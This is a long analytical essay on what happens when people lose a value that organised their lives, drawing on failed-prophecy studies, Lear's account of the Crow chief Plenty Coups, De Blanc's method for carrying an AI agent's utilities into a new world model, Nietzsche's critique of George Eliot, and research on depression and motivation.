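The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, accepts that the study had ethical problems but thinks Kelly's focus on recruiting is narrow. He points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after the prophecy failed. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had similarly criticized earlier research for judging Festinger's theory only by whether believers tried to win converts.

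Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, reply in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) that the theory never predicted that belief always grows after a disappointment, or that it lasts. Festinger and his co-authors listed five conditions for belief to grow. The believers must hold the belief deeply, have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo, and have the support of fellow believers. The prediction must be specific, and its failure undeniable. The Harmon-Joneses also point to a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article later professed stronger belief in his divinity. The experiment comes closer to a loss of faith than any other laboratory study, though people can profess a belief on a questionnaire to show loyalty.

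They are right that the theory doesn't depend on one group in Chicago, but its experimental record is mixed. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) describes a test in 39 laboratories in which 4,898 people wrote an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, people who felt free to refuse should have shifted their opinion more. Writing the essay did shift opinions, but having a choice made no difference. The Harmon-Joneses object that even the people given little choice felt fairly free. They also object that the study being copied had worked only once in two attempts, but this weakens the original result as well as the replication.

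Kelly and Gulyas disagree mainly about which belief failed. Kelly counts only the dated prophecy and the message that explained its failure. One reason to do so is that Festinger compared Martin's group with the Millerites, who expected Christ's return in 1844, and didn't expect them to give up Christianity when that prediction failed. By that standard, Martin lost her belief. But Martin and the Laugheads had organised their lives around contact with beings from space, and they continued to do so, going to Latin America to study alien messages with another writer on the occult. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) opens with words attributed to Martin under her pseudonym and dated 1985, which still warn of fires and raging floods but no longer say when they will come. The case therefore shows how people cope with losing a prediction, and offers little evidence about people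 who lose an organising value.

### Other failed prophecies

Melton, a historian of American religion, argued that this is typical. He wrote that religious groups rarely depend on predictions to hold them together, because members also share wider beliefs and a life with one another. When a prophecy fails, they usually decide that it came true on a spiritual level. One of his examples is the Universal Link, a network of mediums who expected a great revelation through "nuclear evolution" by Christmas 1967. When nothing visible happened, they didn't noticeably recruit more. A year later, one member described an outpouring of cosmic energy over the previous twelve months. Laughead gave a similar spiritual explanation when he told the UFO magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Kelly reads his remark as backtracking, while Melton would probably have read it as a sign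 of survival.

Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed thirty years of such studies and agreed that many groups survive, but warned against relying on the case of Martin's group. Kelly disputes this too. He argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) that researchers mostly study groups that lasted, because those that ended are hard to find, and that even so, most groups in the published cases end. Of the five groups Melton offered as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many members and the fate of one is unknown. Kelly also thinks that groups which base a prophecy on the Bible do better than those which rely on a leader's private revelations. That makes sense if people need some remaining belief to return to, since a believer who decides that the pastor misread Revelation can still believe in the Bible.

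The least supported part of Festinger's theory is the disputed claim that a burst of recruiting follows a failed prophecy. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s saw no such burst, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies reduced recruiting.

The most detailed case is a small Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) observed the sect in four studies between 1980 and 1996 and interviewed members and some former members. The sect's leader, the chiropractor Leland Jensen, announced that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980. Members built fallout shelters, stocked them with food and handed out thousands of leaflets. The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions.

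Afterwards, recruiting stopped. Jensen made an emotional speech urging his followers to teach as never before, but nobody took any of the books he had brought for them to give out. Members were confused and demoralised, and far fewer came to meetings. Yet nobody left for six months, and those who did leave mostly blamed quarrels or points of doctrine. Those who stayed said that God had been testing them and that they had neglected the basic teachings of their faith.

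Jensen and his deputy Neal Chase predicted disasters for 19 more dates by 1995, and none happened. Much as Festinger would have predicted, they sent out press releases after each failure, and Chase once claimed "a 100 percent track record". The ordinary members took each date less seriously than the one before. In 1986, when Halley's comet was predicted to hit the earth, they hardly prepared, and the next morning they went to work or looked after their children. By 1996, Balch's team found only one member who still placed much weight on the predictions.

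Over those years, the members found other things to do. They ran a television show, started a choir, held Sunday services and demonstrated against American policy on Iraq, though they had never before tried to change political events. A twelve-person council held long meetings about rules and its plans for a world government. Some former council members thought the new offices and activities were meant to keep people motivated as the predictions lost influence. Others linked them to the death of Jensen's wife, which had made him think about who would carry on his work. Balch and colleagues call this shift goal displacement, in which an organisation replaces its original aim with ones it can achieve.

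This is better evidence of rebuilding than a growth questionnaire, because observers recorded what the members did as well as what they said. Balch's team would have concluded from statements alone that little had changed, since the group's rhetoric stayed as apocalyptic as ever. But the researchers mostly followed people who stayed. The new council drove some members away by interfering in their private lives, and there is little record of what they lived for afterwards. The members also never lost their religion. The failed dates left their faith, friends and weekly routine intact, and their new activities grew out of these. People who had lost those as well would have had much less to build on.

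## The view that old values are kept or reinterpreted

Jensen's followers found new things to do, but they did them for the religion they already had. Perhaps most people who lose a value that organised their lives likewise never have to build a purpose from nothing. They may keep the old value but change what its central word refers to, or keep it unchanged and stop asking what justifies it.

### Plenty Coups and the end of the buffalo

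The Crow hunted buffalo in what is now southeastern Montana and northern Wyoming, and fought neighbouring tribes to protect their hunting grounds. By the mid-1880s the buffalo were gone, the US government had outlawed war between the tribes, and the Crow were living on a reservation. In 1927 their chief, Plenty Coups, then about eighty, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman. He talked freely about his youth but said little about his later life. He said that once the buffalo were gone, the Crow lost heart and never recovered, and that "after this nothing happened."

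In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear asked what the words "After this nothing happened", spoken by the Crow chief Plenty Coups, would mean if they were true. Lear set aside the reading that Plenty Coups was only saying he was depressed, because it takes a remark about the world to be about his mood.

His own reading starts from how the Crow won honour. A coup was an act of bravery in war, such as striking an enemy before killing him, or planting a "coup stick" in the ground to mark a line that the warrior would die rather than give up. This forced the enemy to recognise a Crow boundary, which mattered to a people who moved with the herds. After the wars ended, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but he would not be planting a coup stick. Lear compares this to ordering a buffalo burger. A customer can still order one after the last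 buffalo has died, but if restaurants no longer exist, nothing she says can count as ordering.

*A Different Kind of Courage* (Taylor 2007), a review of Lear's book, explains why the loss went so deep. A violinist who can never give another concert is still a wife, a churchgoer or a friend, and can find other work. Few parts of Crow life were separate from war in this way. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited them in the early twentieth century, found that girls as well as boys got their names from a famous man's exploits, that women danced wearing scalps, and that people prayed mainly about war. A father who could not pass on a warrior's skills no longer knew what a father was supposed to do. This is close to case (b) in the invented example, where one loss leads to the loss of the other values.

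### A thinner kind of courage

Lear argued that Plenty Coups found a way forward by giving courage a new meaning. Crow courage was what philosophers call a thick concept, one that carries a lot of detail about what it covers. It included particular acts, such as planting the stick, but also the purpose of protecting Crow land and a disposition to face danger steadily without being reckless. Reservation life made the acts impossible, but the Crow could still lose their land, and they could still respond to that threat with cowardice or recklessness. So they could drop the acts from the concept and keep the rest.

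Lear used Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes to describe what remained. A courageous person in Plenty Coups's position is neither too frightened to look at what has happened nor so angry that they lash out at it. They take real risks to pursue something good before they fully understand what it will be.

The Crow also had to recognise the new meaning as their own, and for this Plenty Coups could draw on a dream. At nine or ten he had gone into the Crazy Mountains to seek a vision, as Crow boys did. In the dream he saw the buffalo vanish into a hole and cattle come out in their place. Then a storm flattened a forest except for one tree, the home of the chickadee, a small bird that listens to others and learns from their successes and failures. The elders took this to mean that the buffalo would disappear forever and the whites would take over the country, but that the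 Crow might keep their lands if they learned to listen like the chickadee.

Plenty Coups sided with the US army against the Sioux and Cheyenne. In the early twentieth century he led delegations of tribal attorneys to Washington, where they successfully lobbied to keep control of large territories, and he urged young Crow to go to university. He also laid his coup stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. According to Tucker's review *Radical Hope* (2009), Lear interprets this apparent surrender as planting the stick once more, with a thinner meaning that might survive in the new world.

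Lear called the attitude of the chief, Plenty Coups, radical hope, which is hope for a good future that one does not yet have the concepts to describe. Plenty Coups committed himself before he had a new meaning for the old values, unlike a former believer who goes on serving "the divine" but already takes it to mean the good in other people.

### Objections to Lear

Lear has never claimed to know what Plenty Coups meant. In the University of Notre Dame interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he said he had asked what the chief might have meant if he were trying to say something true. His book therefore makes a good case that a people could reinterpret a value like this, but a much weaker case that reinterpretation motivated Plenty Coups.

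The chief himself gave a simpler motive. He said the Crow had joined the whites not because they loved them or hated the Sioux, but because nothing else would save their country. Wanting to keep their land didn't require a new concept of courage, and he could have wanted it in the same way before and after the buffalo disappeared. That would make him more like the believer in case (a), who loses one value and acts on the next. The Crow also had almost thirty years to prepare for the loss, because he had his dream in the mid-1850s. Few people who lose a faith have that long.

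In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that Lear had confused a way of life that has become impossible with one that has become unintelligible. He illustrated the difference by comparing losing the person you love with falling out of love. Someone who has lost a lover longs to have them back, while someone who has fallen out of love can't understand what they saw in the person and would find their return embarrassing. Dreyfus pointed out that both of Lear's restaurant stories are about loss, since a customer can miss buffalo burgers even in a world without restaurants. Her old life would stop making sense to her only if she became a crusading vegetarian, disgusted that anyone ever wanted a buffalo burger.

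Lear (2009), in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, replied that practical intelligibility breaks down, and that people overlook this because they treat the problem as one of theoretical reason. The distinction seems to be that Plenty Coups could still explain what a coup was, but could not use the idea to decide what to do the next morning. If so, Lear's answer is good, and Dreyfus's comparison is still useful for other cases. Mill had lost his enthusiasm for reform. A former believer may miss God badly or may be embarrassed at ever having prayed, and only one who still feels drawn to the old value has much to reinterpret.

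Lear also wrote that once the world of intertribal war had broken down, nothing could count as counting coups. The life of Joseph Medicine Crow, born in 1913, complicates this claim. By tradition, a Crow had to do four things to become a chief: touch a fallen enemy, take an enemy's weapon, steal a horse from an enemy camp and lead a successful war party. The National Park Service's *Joseph Medicine Crow* describes how he did all four as an American soldier in the Second World War. He collided with a German in an alley and knocked the rifle from his hand, and he led a squad through land mines to fetch ammunition. Before dawn one day, he mounted one of the enemy's horses, gave a war whoop and drove the others over a hill. According to the Buffalo Bill Center of the West's *Counting Coup on the Plains and Overseas* (2016), the elders asked about his war deeds when he got home and told him that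 he was a war chief.

Sixty years after the Crow moved to the reservation, the elders still applied the old standard in full. Its original purpose was gone, since the war in Germany was not fought to defend Crow hunting grounds. The Montana Office of Public Instruction, summarising Medicine Crow's memoir, says that the time for counting coup in the traditional sense is past, but that he was able to count all four coups. On Lear's reading, Plenty Coups kept the purpose of courage and gave up the acts, which is the reverse of what the elders did. Lear knew that war service had revived Crow customs, and his book ends with the ceremony that greets returning warriors, but the example suggests that the old concept had lacked opportunities for use more than it had broken down.

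People can also stretch an old concept to cover very different acts. Lear recalled in the interview that the Crow curator Nina Sanders spent a year fighting over how to stage an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, and that a tribal leader then told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear saw the concept coming back to life in a form Plenty Coups could never have imagined. But a speaker at a celebration may use old words as a compliment without meaning them in their old sense. Chokr, in his review *Radical Hope*, asks whether the Crow survived only by no longer being Crow in any recognisable way. The same worry applies to values. If every later use of a word counts as the old value surviving, then no value can ever be lost, and we learn nothing about people from the claim that they keep their values.

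The theologians Hauerwas and Toole (2007), in their review *Radical Hope*, object to how Lear uses the story. He offers the Crow as a lesson for Americans who felt vulnerable after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hauerwas and Toole reply that American culture destroyed the Crow, so his insights are "unwittingly parasitic upon genocide". They also defend the Sioux chief Sitting Bull, who supported the Ghost Dance, a ritual meant to remove the whites and bring back the buffalo. Lear thought the dancers had mistaken a wish for reality. Hauerwas and Toole answer that Christians also believe in a magical transformation of the world, and that many Crow and Sioux found hope by converting to Christianity.

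Those converts matter here because they seem to have adopted a new value, though some may have seen it as their old one. Lear does not count how many Crow took each path. Taylor writes that peoples in this position commonly suffer demoralisation, addiction and domestic violence, so Plenty Coups, who avoided despair, may be a poor guide to what most people do. Taylor is also unsure whether anyone could sustain radical hope without a faith of some kind. The Crow believed that God protected them, and they still trusted dreams, so Plenty Coups may have had a good deal of faith to draw on.

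### A translation between models

De Blanc tried to show how an artificial agent could do this exactly. Suppose it has an old model with a utility for each state, and a new model with no utilities. For each state of the new model, the agent works out which states of the old one it corresponds to, and with what probabilities. The new state's utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

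U_new(n) = sum over all old states o of P(o given n) × U_old(o)

The hard part is finding the correspondence. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on how the two models behave, not on the names of their states, so he looked for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that would let either model stand in for the other. For any state and action in the new model, translating the state into the old model, working out what the action leads to there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same result as the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measured the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. He added them up over all actions and observations in both directions and looked for the translations that made the total smallest.

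His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is worth 1, while everywhere else is worth 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave this result, to within rounding:

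| Location in the new corridor | What the agent sees | Matching location in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left end | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Neither end | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Neither end | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | Neither end | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Right end | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore still goes to the right end. The goal carries over because the right end is the only place where the agent sees the right-hand wall, and the only place where a step to the right changes nothing. If the program matched the old right end to the new location 4, the two models would differ on what the agent sees there.

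The same translation preserves other goals less well. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old location 3, the new location 4 would get a utility of 1 and the new location 3 a utility of about 0.5. The agent would go to location 4, one step short of the right end. Someone who had told it to stand "third from the left" would have expected location 3. The calculation uses only the structure of the two models, so it can't take into account why anyone wanted the agent to stand there.

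De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical to compute for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. He left it to others to handle continuous models and to find translations efficiently between larger, more structured models.

The method can keep too much of an old value as well as too little, as when someone loses their faith. Suppose a believer thought that God never intervenes in any way people can observe. The old and new models then predict the same experiences, so the best translation matches each state of the godless world to the same state with God in it. Using the old utilities, this person goes on serving a God they no longer believe in. A commenter under Wei Dai's post on ontological crises in humans deliberately proposed something like this. The commenter suggested that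 a former believer could adopt the rule of following the wishes God would have if he were real, and argued that this makes at least as much sense as modelling oneself on any other fictional character. A person could live like that, but if they took the rule literally, they would probably keep going to church.

### Keeping the old model

Dai thought in 2012 that people keep their everyday model of the world and patch it with physics where that helps, so they hardly ever translate their values into physical terms. He found this rather clever. For example, someone can use physics to develop a better painkiller without deciding which movements of particles count as pain.

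The patch works only as long as the everyday model still does. Dai expected trouble in a future where a person might have a vast number of copies, or where minds merge into groups without clear boundaries. Someone who believes in one person, one vote would then have to decide whether a million copies of one man get a million votes. The Crow had already faced something similar, because no extra rule could repair a model built around hunting and war. But people who lose a religion usually still live among the same neighbours and objects, so patching may well be enough for them.

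The commenters argued about whether that is also true of someone who ranks God's will above everything else and who, without God, would act on preferences that had hardly ever counted. The problem looks worse for someone who derives every moral claim from the single rule that we ought to do what God wants, since without God they have no rules left.

The reply was that nobody really has such preferences. Religious people often break what they take to be God's commands, which suggests that God's approval was always only one of the things they cared about. Anyone who did rank God first would keep obeying after losing their faith, because a careful reasoner never puts the probability of God's existence at exactly zero, and any chance at all would outrank everything else. On this view, people who claim to have such preferences are mostly professing a theory, and when it fails they can drop it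 and "fall back to doing what they were doing all along."

The reply is persuasive about most people, but sin is weaker evidence of a person's priorities than it seems. A man who gets drunk and spends the next day repenting may rank God first but lack self-control, much as a smoker can sincerely want to quit. The choices he makes when he is calm, has time to think and has something to give up would be a better guide to his priorities.

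In Arbital's entry on rescuing a utility function, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed that by default, discovering what something is made of shouldn't change whether we care about it. He compared this to astronomy, where a new theory is expected to "save the phenomena", meaning it must reproduce the ordinary observations people already had. After we learn that the earth goes round the sun, the sun should still appear to rise each day. Similarly, if someone's new physics seems to show that pain doesn't matter because there are only particles, they should suspect that they have translated "pain" badly into the terms of the new theory.

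This advice is about what people should do, but what they actually do varies. Another commenter under Dai's post gave the example of free will. When people learn that they are physical systems, some deny it, while others change their idea of free will to one that a physical system could have. The advice is hard to apply to God, who has no parts to care about on the new view. But a believer may have loved God for being just and merciful, and justice and mercy still exist.

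### Nietzsche against George Eliot

The English novelist George Eliot gave up evangelical Christianity in her early twenties but kept its demands of duty and sympathy. In 1854 she published a translation of *The Essence of Christianity* by the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who argued that people had made God out of the best human qualities. On his account, someone who stops believing in God can go on loving the qualities they loved in him, and gives up only a mistaken belief about where those qualities came from.

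Friedrich Nietzsche attacked Eliot by name in *Twilight of the Idols* (1889). He wrote that the English get rid of the Christian God and then cling all the more firmly to Christian morality. He thought they had no right to it, because Christianity is a system that breaks when belief in God is removed. It assumes that only God knows what is good and evil, so its morality is a command that nobody may question and that has no authority if God did not give it. Nietzsche said that when the English feel they simply know right from wrong, they are showing how thoroughly Christianity has trained them and that they have forgotten where their morality came from.

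Nietzsche agrees that people keep their old values, at least for a while, but disputes whether they are entitled to them. He accepted that Eliot was still moved by her old values and complained that nothing justified them any longer. These positions are consistent because a person can be strongly moved by something they cannot justify.

The best reply is that many people never held their morality because of its foundation. A child learns not to hit her brother long before she understands what a divine command is, partly because she can see that he is crying. If someone later teaches her that God forbids cruelty, she gains an explanation for a value she already has. If she stops believing the explanation, she keeps the value, like the believer in case (a) who went home to a family they already loved. Many Christians would add that God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, which means it would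 be wrong even if God did not forbid it. A commenter under Dai's post described a similar experience. He stopped believing that the universe has meaning, was depressed for about two weeks, and then noticed that he still cared about things and did not need the universe to have meaning in order to do so.

The reply works better for kindness than for keeping the Sabbath, which few people would have thought of without the command. So a former believer might keep one part of a religion's morality and drop another without inconsistency. Nietzsche could still say that the child's parents taught her which tears matter, and that they had learned it from a Christian culture. He can also explain religious residue, the beliefs and habits that persist after people leave a religion, because he expected people to go on feeling Christian for some time. The two explanations differ most clearly in what they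 predict for people whose families gave up religion generations ago. If Nietzsche was right, their sympathy for the weak should fade as the Christian training does, unless something else now teaches it.

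## The view that motivation itself fails

The fourth answer is that no drive is guaranteed to remain when someone loses an organising value. They may also lose interest in food, company and staying alive. Nietzsche and George Eliot disagreed about whether a former believer has a right to the old morality, but both assumed that such a person still cares about something. Anyone who expects people to fall back on pleasure or find a new purpose assumes this too.

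De Blanc may be right that no change of belief can make pleasure meaningless, but Mill's indifference to music suggests that pleasure can fail without such a change. A defender of the fourth answer has to show that any motive can fail in this way and that losing an organising value can trigger the failure. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### Klinger's cycle

The psychologist Eric Klinger (1975), in *Consequences of Commitment to and Disengagement from Incentives*, argued that people who lose a goal that matters to them tend to go through four stages. First they try harder. When that fails, they get angry. Then they become depressed and lose interest in other things as well as in the goal. Finally they recover, and other goals begin to attract them. Klinger thought this depression was a normal part of giving up a goal.

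*Frustrative nonreward* (2026), a review of research on animals that stop getting a reward they expect, suggests why letting go might hurt. An animal becomes attached to a place that has food. When the food runs out, the unpleasant surprise quickly breaks the attachment, so the animal looks elsewhere. But this explains only why the animal gives up on that place. Losing interest in everything else, as Klinger's depressed people do, would seem to make finding a new source of food harder.

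The order of Klinger's stages is also uncertain. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) pools studies of people who had trouble reaching their goals. People were more likely to give up if they were already torn between continuing and stopping, felt threatened, or heard that they were doing badly. There was not enough evidence that their mood made them give up, though it may have changed how they weighed the drawbacks. *You have to let go sometimes* (2022), another review, adds that researchers have rarely studied how letting go unfolds, and that some people may do it abruptly while others waver for a long time.

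*A reduced state of being* is an interview study of young adults in Singapore with depressive disorders. One participant compared the illness to "a stop button in my life." Another had been arranging their life and interests around a career in the public service, which sounds much like an organising value. The researchers placed the start of depression at the point where people let go of goals they could not reach. But the second participant said that depression had changed the direction of their life, so the illness may have ended the ambition.

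Someone who loses an ordinary goal has an advantage over someone who loses an organising value. Macmillan's *The Positive Spiral of Recovery*, a textbook figure, illustrates a theory in which people recover from losing a goal by asking what higher goal it served and finding another way to reach that one. A man who loses the job he held to support his children, for example, can look for another way to support them. A believer who served God above everything else has no higher goal to guide the search for a replacement.

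### Passivity as the default

In the 1960s Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, then graduate students in Pennsylvania, gave electric shocks to dogs. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each of these was paired with a dog that received the same shocks but could not end them. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been unable to end the earlier shocks failed to learn this, while the other two groups soon did. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs that failed had learned that nothing they did mattered and had stopped trying, which they called learned helplessness.

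Half a century later, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their original theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. They concluded that passivity is the unlearned response to a long ordeal, and that an animal can learn that it has control.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain how this works in rats. Long shocks strongly activate brainstem cells that release the chemical messenger serotonin in areas that govern fear and escape. If a rat can end the shock by turning a wheel, a region at the front of its brain detects this and quietens those cells. When researchers silenced this region, rats still learned to turn the wheel, but afterwards they were as passive as rats without control. When researchers activated it in rats that could not end the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. Even one experience of control protected male rats against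 the effects of inescapable shocks later in life.

If the revised theory is right, animals don't automatically turn to comfort after an ordeal. Rats that could not stop the shocks ate and drank less and spent less time with other rats. Even rats that could stop the shocks lost some of their preference for sugar water and ran less on their wheels, so control protected some motives but not others.

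But the rats are a poor model of a person who has lost a faith. Their passivity usually lasts two or three days. According to *Animal models of major depression*, some rodents never become helpless, and Baratta and colleagues found that control did not protect female rats unless researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor. The helpless rats were more afraid than other rats, so they still had a drive to avoid harm but didn't act on it.

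A closer analogy might be a believer who prayed for the sick and felt some control over what happened to them. When the belief goes, the feeling of control goes too, and on the revised theory the person might become passive without learning anything new. This is speculation, though Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, link a repeated sense of having no control to depression in people, but depressed people may also underestimate the control they have.

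### Working for rewards

Anhedonia is reduced interest or pleasure, including less willingness to work for rewards. In *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009) tested a direct measure of this willingness on 61 students. As *When effort pays off* describes the task, a person chooses between pressing a button 30 times with the index finger for a small reward and 100 times with the little finger of the weaker hand for a larger one. Before choosing, they see the odds that the round will bring any reward. Students with more anhedonia chose the harder option less often.

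In 2012 Treadway gave the task to patients with depression. They were less willing than healthy people to do the hard version, and their choices depended less on the size of the reward and the odds of winning it. But Treadway had not adjusted the task to each person's strength, and the larger reward always came with the harder work, so a patient who refused the hard version might have cared less about the money or minded the effort more.

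*A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* (Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues, 2025) used a task that can separate these explanations. Participants saw a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples and decided whether to squeeze a handle for three seconds to win them. The squeeze took 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the person's maximum strength, and each level of effort was paired with each number of apples. The participants, all unmedicated, were 41 people with depression, 46 who had recovered from it, 36 healthy people with a depressed close relative and 57 healthy people with no such relative.

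They then fitted a formula to each person's choices. It starts with a general readiness to accept, which is the same for every offer, then adds the value of the apples and subtracts an amount for the effort. The higher the total, the more likely the person is to accept. In a simplified version with invented numbers, readiness is 2, each apple adds 1 and each per cent of effort takes away 0.1.

| What changes | 3 apples, 20% effort | 12 apples, 20% effort | 12 apples, 80% effort |
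|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Apples are worth half as much | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Effort costs twice as much | 1 | 10 | −2 |
| Readiness falls from 2 to −2 | −1 | 8 | 2 |

Someone who cared less about rewards would differ most from other people when there were many apples, while someone who minded effort more would differ most on the hardest squeezes. Someone with lower readiness would value every offer less by the same amount, and so would refuse offers that would otherwise be barely worth accepting.

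Valton and colleagues found lower readiness in people with current or past depression, who accepted fewer offers than people who had never been depressed, by 0.38 standard deviations. They valued the apples and minded the effort about as much as the others did. In the invented example, this would be like making the believer less willing to do anything, by the same amount whatever the reward or effort.

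It isn't clear what readiness is. Valton and colleagues suggest that depressed people may be less confident that they can manage the effort, even though they succeeded as often as the others. The recovered group was no readier than the depressed group, so low readiness may come before depression or be a lasting effect of it. The evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests, because the currently depressed group did not clearly differ from the healthy people with no depressed relative. The difference appeared when the researchers pooled groups or compared patients with the relatives.

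Everyone in this study accepted at least 40 per cent of the offers, so none of them had stopped working for rewards. But the study may have missed people who had, since someone who can't get out of bed is unlikely to volunteer for an experiment.

Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers*, pooled 48 earlier studies with 3,154 people. Across all tasks, depressed people responded less to rewards than healthy people did, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was largest, at 0.64 standard deviations, in tasks where people make a difficult judgement and one answer is rewarded more often than the other. Depressed people shifted less towards the more often rewarded answer than healthy people did. Rewards sped up both groups by almost the same amount.

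These averages are probably somewhat too high, because there were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The studies had about 33 people in each group, and Halahakoon and colleagues calculated that a study would need 133 to detect such an effect reliably. Studies of patients with more anhedonia did not find larger gaps, although larger gaps would be expected if the tasks measure anhedonia.

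### Sensitivity or learning

A person may fail to pursue a reward because it does little for them or because they are slow to learn where it comes from. Computational models separate the two with a rule for updating expectations:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (sensitivity × reward − old expectation)

Suppose a button gives a reward of 1 every time, and a person starts out expecting nothing. If their sensitivity is 0.5 and their learning rate is 0.5, they expect 0.25 after one press. Someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a learning rate of 0.25 also expects 0.25. After ten presses, the first person expects 0.50 and the second expects 0.94. The second person learns more slowly but has nearly reached the true value, which the first will never reach because of their lower sensitivity.

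Quentin Huys and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping Anhedonia onto Reinforcement Learning*, applied a model of this kind to 392 sessions from six sets of data. Depression and anhedonia lowered sensitivity to reward more than they lowered the learning rate. Valton and colleagues found normal sensitivity, but their participants saw the reward before each choice, while Huys's had to discover which answer paid better. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a third result, from Isabel Berwian and colleagues, in which people who had recovered on antidepressants minded effort more than healthy people did. The modellers agree that people with a history of depression do less for rewards, but they give three different explanations.

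### Pleasure without pursuit

People may also fail to pursue things they would enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the pursuit "wanting" and the enjoyment "liking", and he showed that an animal can lose the first and keep the second. He and his colleagues studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive the search for rewards. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. Yet when sugar water touched their tongues, they licked their lips as other rats do.

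This is strong evidence against assuming that hunger will still motivate when other motives fail. The rats needed food, had it in front of them and, judging by their facial reactions, seemed to like it, yet they did not eat. They had brain damage, though, so the result may not apply to people who have only stopped believing in God.

Depression seems to involve a milder loss of motivation. Valton and colleagues cite several studies in which depressed people's pleasure in the moment was fairly normal. Depressed people find sweet tastes about as pleasant as others do, and in diary studies pleasant events lift their mood, if anything, more than other people's. If Tolstoy's traveller over the pit were depressed, he would enjoy honey that fell on his tongue but might not make the effort to reach for it.

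Ng, Alloy and Smith (2019) pooled 41 imaging studies in *Meta-analysis of reward processing in major depressive disorder reveals distinct abnormalities* and found that depressed people's responses to reward were weaker in one part of the brain's reward circuit and stronger in another. Brain scans therefore don't show a general dulling either.

Marie-Laure Cléry-Melin and colleagues (2011), in *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, measured how hard people gripped a handle to win money while they looked at emotional or neutral pictures. Larger sums made healthy people grip harder, but not depressed patients. Emotional pictures did make the patients grip harder, though the pictures had nothing to do with the money. So the patients were able to grip harder than they did for money alone, and they still responded to emotion. Mill's recovery also began with a scene that made him cry, though little should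 be concluded from the resemblance.

### Appetite and the wish to live

Kyle Simmons and colleagues (2016) estimate that about 48 per cent of depressed people lose their appetite and about 35 per cent have an increased one. Comfort eating is therefore a real response to depression, but a less common one than eating less. This is evidence against the idea that pleasure and survival still motivate people when other motives fail, since depressed people should then at least go on eating.

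Thoughts of suicide are also a common symptom of depression, and some people die by suicide, so people can lose the wish to live. But many people who think about suicide still want relief from pain that they cannot see an end to, and wanting relief is a motive. Most people with such thoughts never attempt suicide, and the thoughts often fade as the depression lifts.

John Leach's *'Give-up-itis' Revisited* (2018) makes the most extreme claim, that people can die after losing their motivation. The term dates from the Korean War, when medical officers used it for prisoners who seemed to die because they had stopped trying to live. Leach collected similar accounts from shipwrecks and concentration camps and described five stages, in which people withdraw from others, become apathetic, stop starting anything for themselves, stop responding even to pain and hunger, and then die. He suspected a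 fault in a brain circuit that depends on dopamine. He also reported that people could recover if others got them moving or if they came to feel that they had some control again, as one would expect from Baratta's results with male rats.

The cases are suggestive at best, because the prisoners were usually starving, ill or injured, and others described their decline from memory. A comrade who watched a man stop talking and then die might easily have blamed loss of will for a death caused by infection. Leach proposed a mechanism, but nobody has measured it in people who were dying this way.

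### Demoralisation

Doctors who treat the seriously ill describe a state, demoralisation, that seems to fall short of this. *How to Recognize and Treat Demoralization Syndrome in Medical Illness* (Chopra, 2022) lists its features as hopelessness, helplessness, a sense of failure, and the loss of meaning and purpose. It affects 13 to 18 per cent of people with cancer or another progressive disease. Patients are more likely to be demoralised if they live alone, are single or have many physical symptoms. The stage of the cancer, its site and the time since diagnosis usually make no difference.

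Chopra distinguishes demoralisation from depression in two ways. Demoralised people do not look forward to things but can enjoy them when they happen, while depressed people have lost both kinds of pleasure. Demoralised people fail to act because they feel incompetent, and depressed people because they lack motivation. If this is right, a demoralised patient who sees no point in her future may still laugh when her grandson visits, although that pleasure would not get her to arrange the visit.

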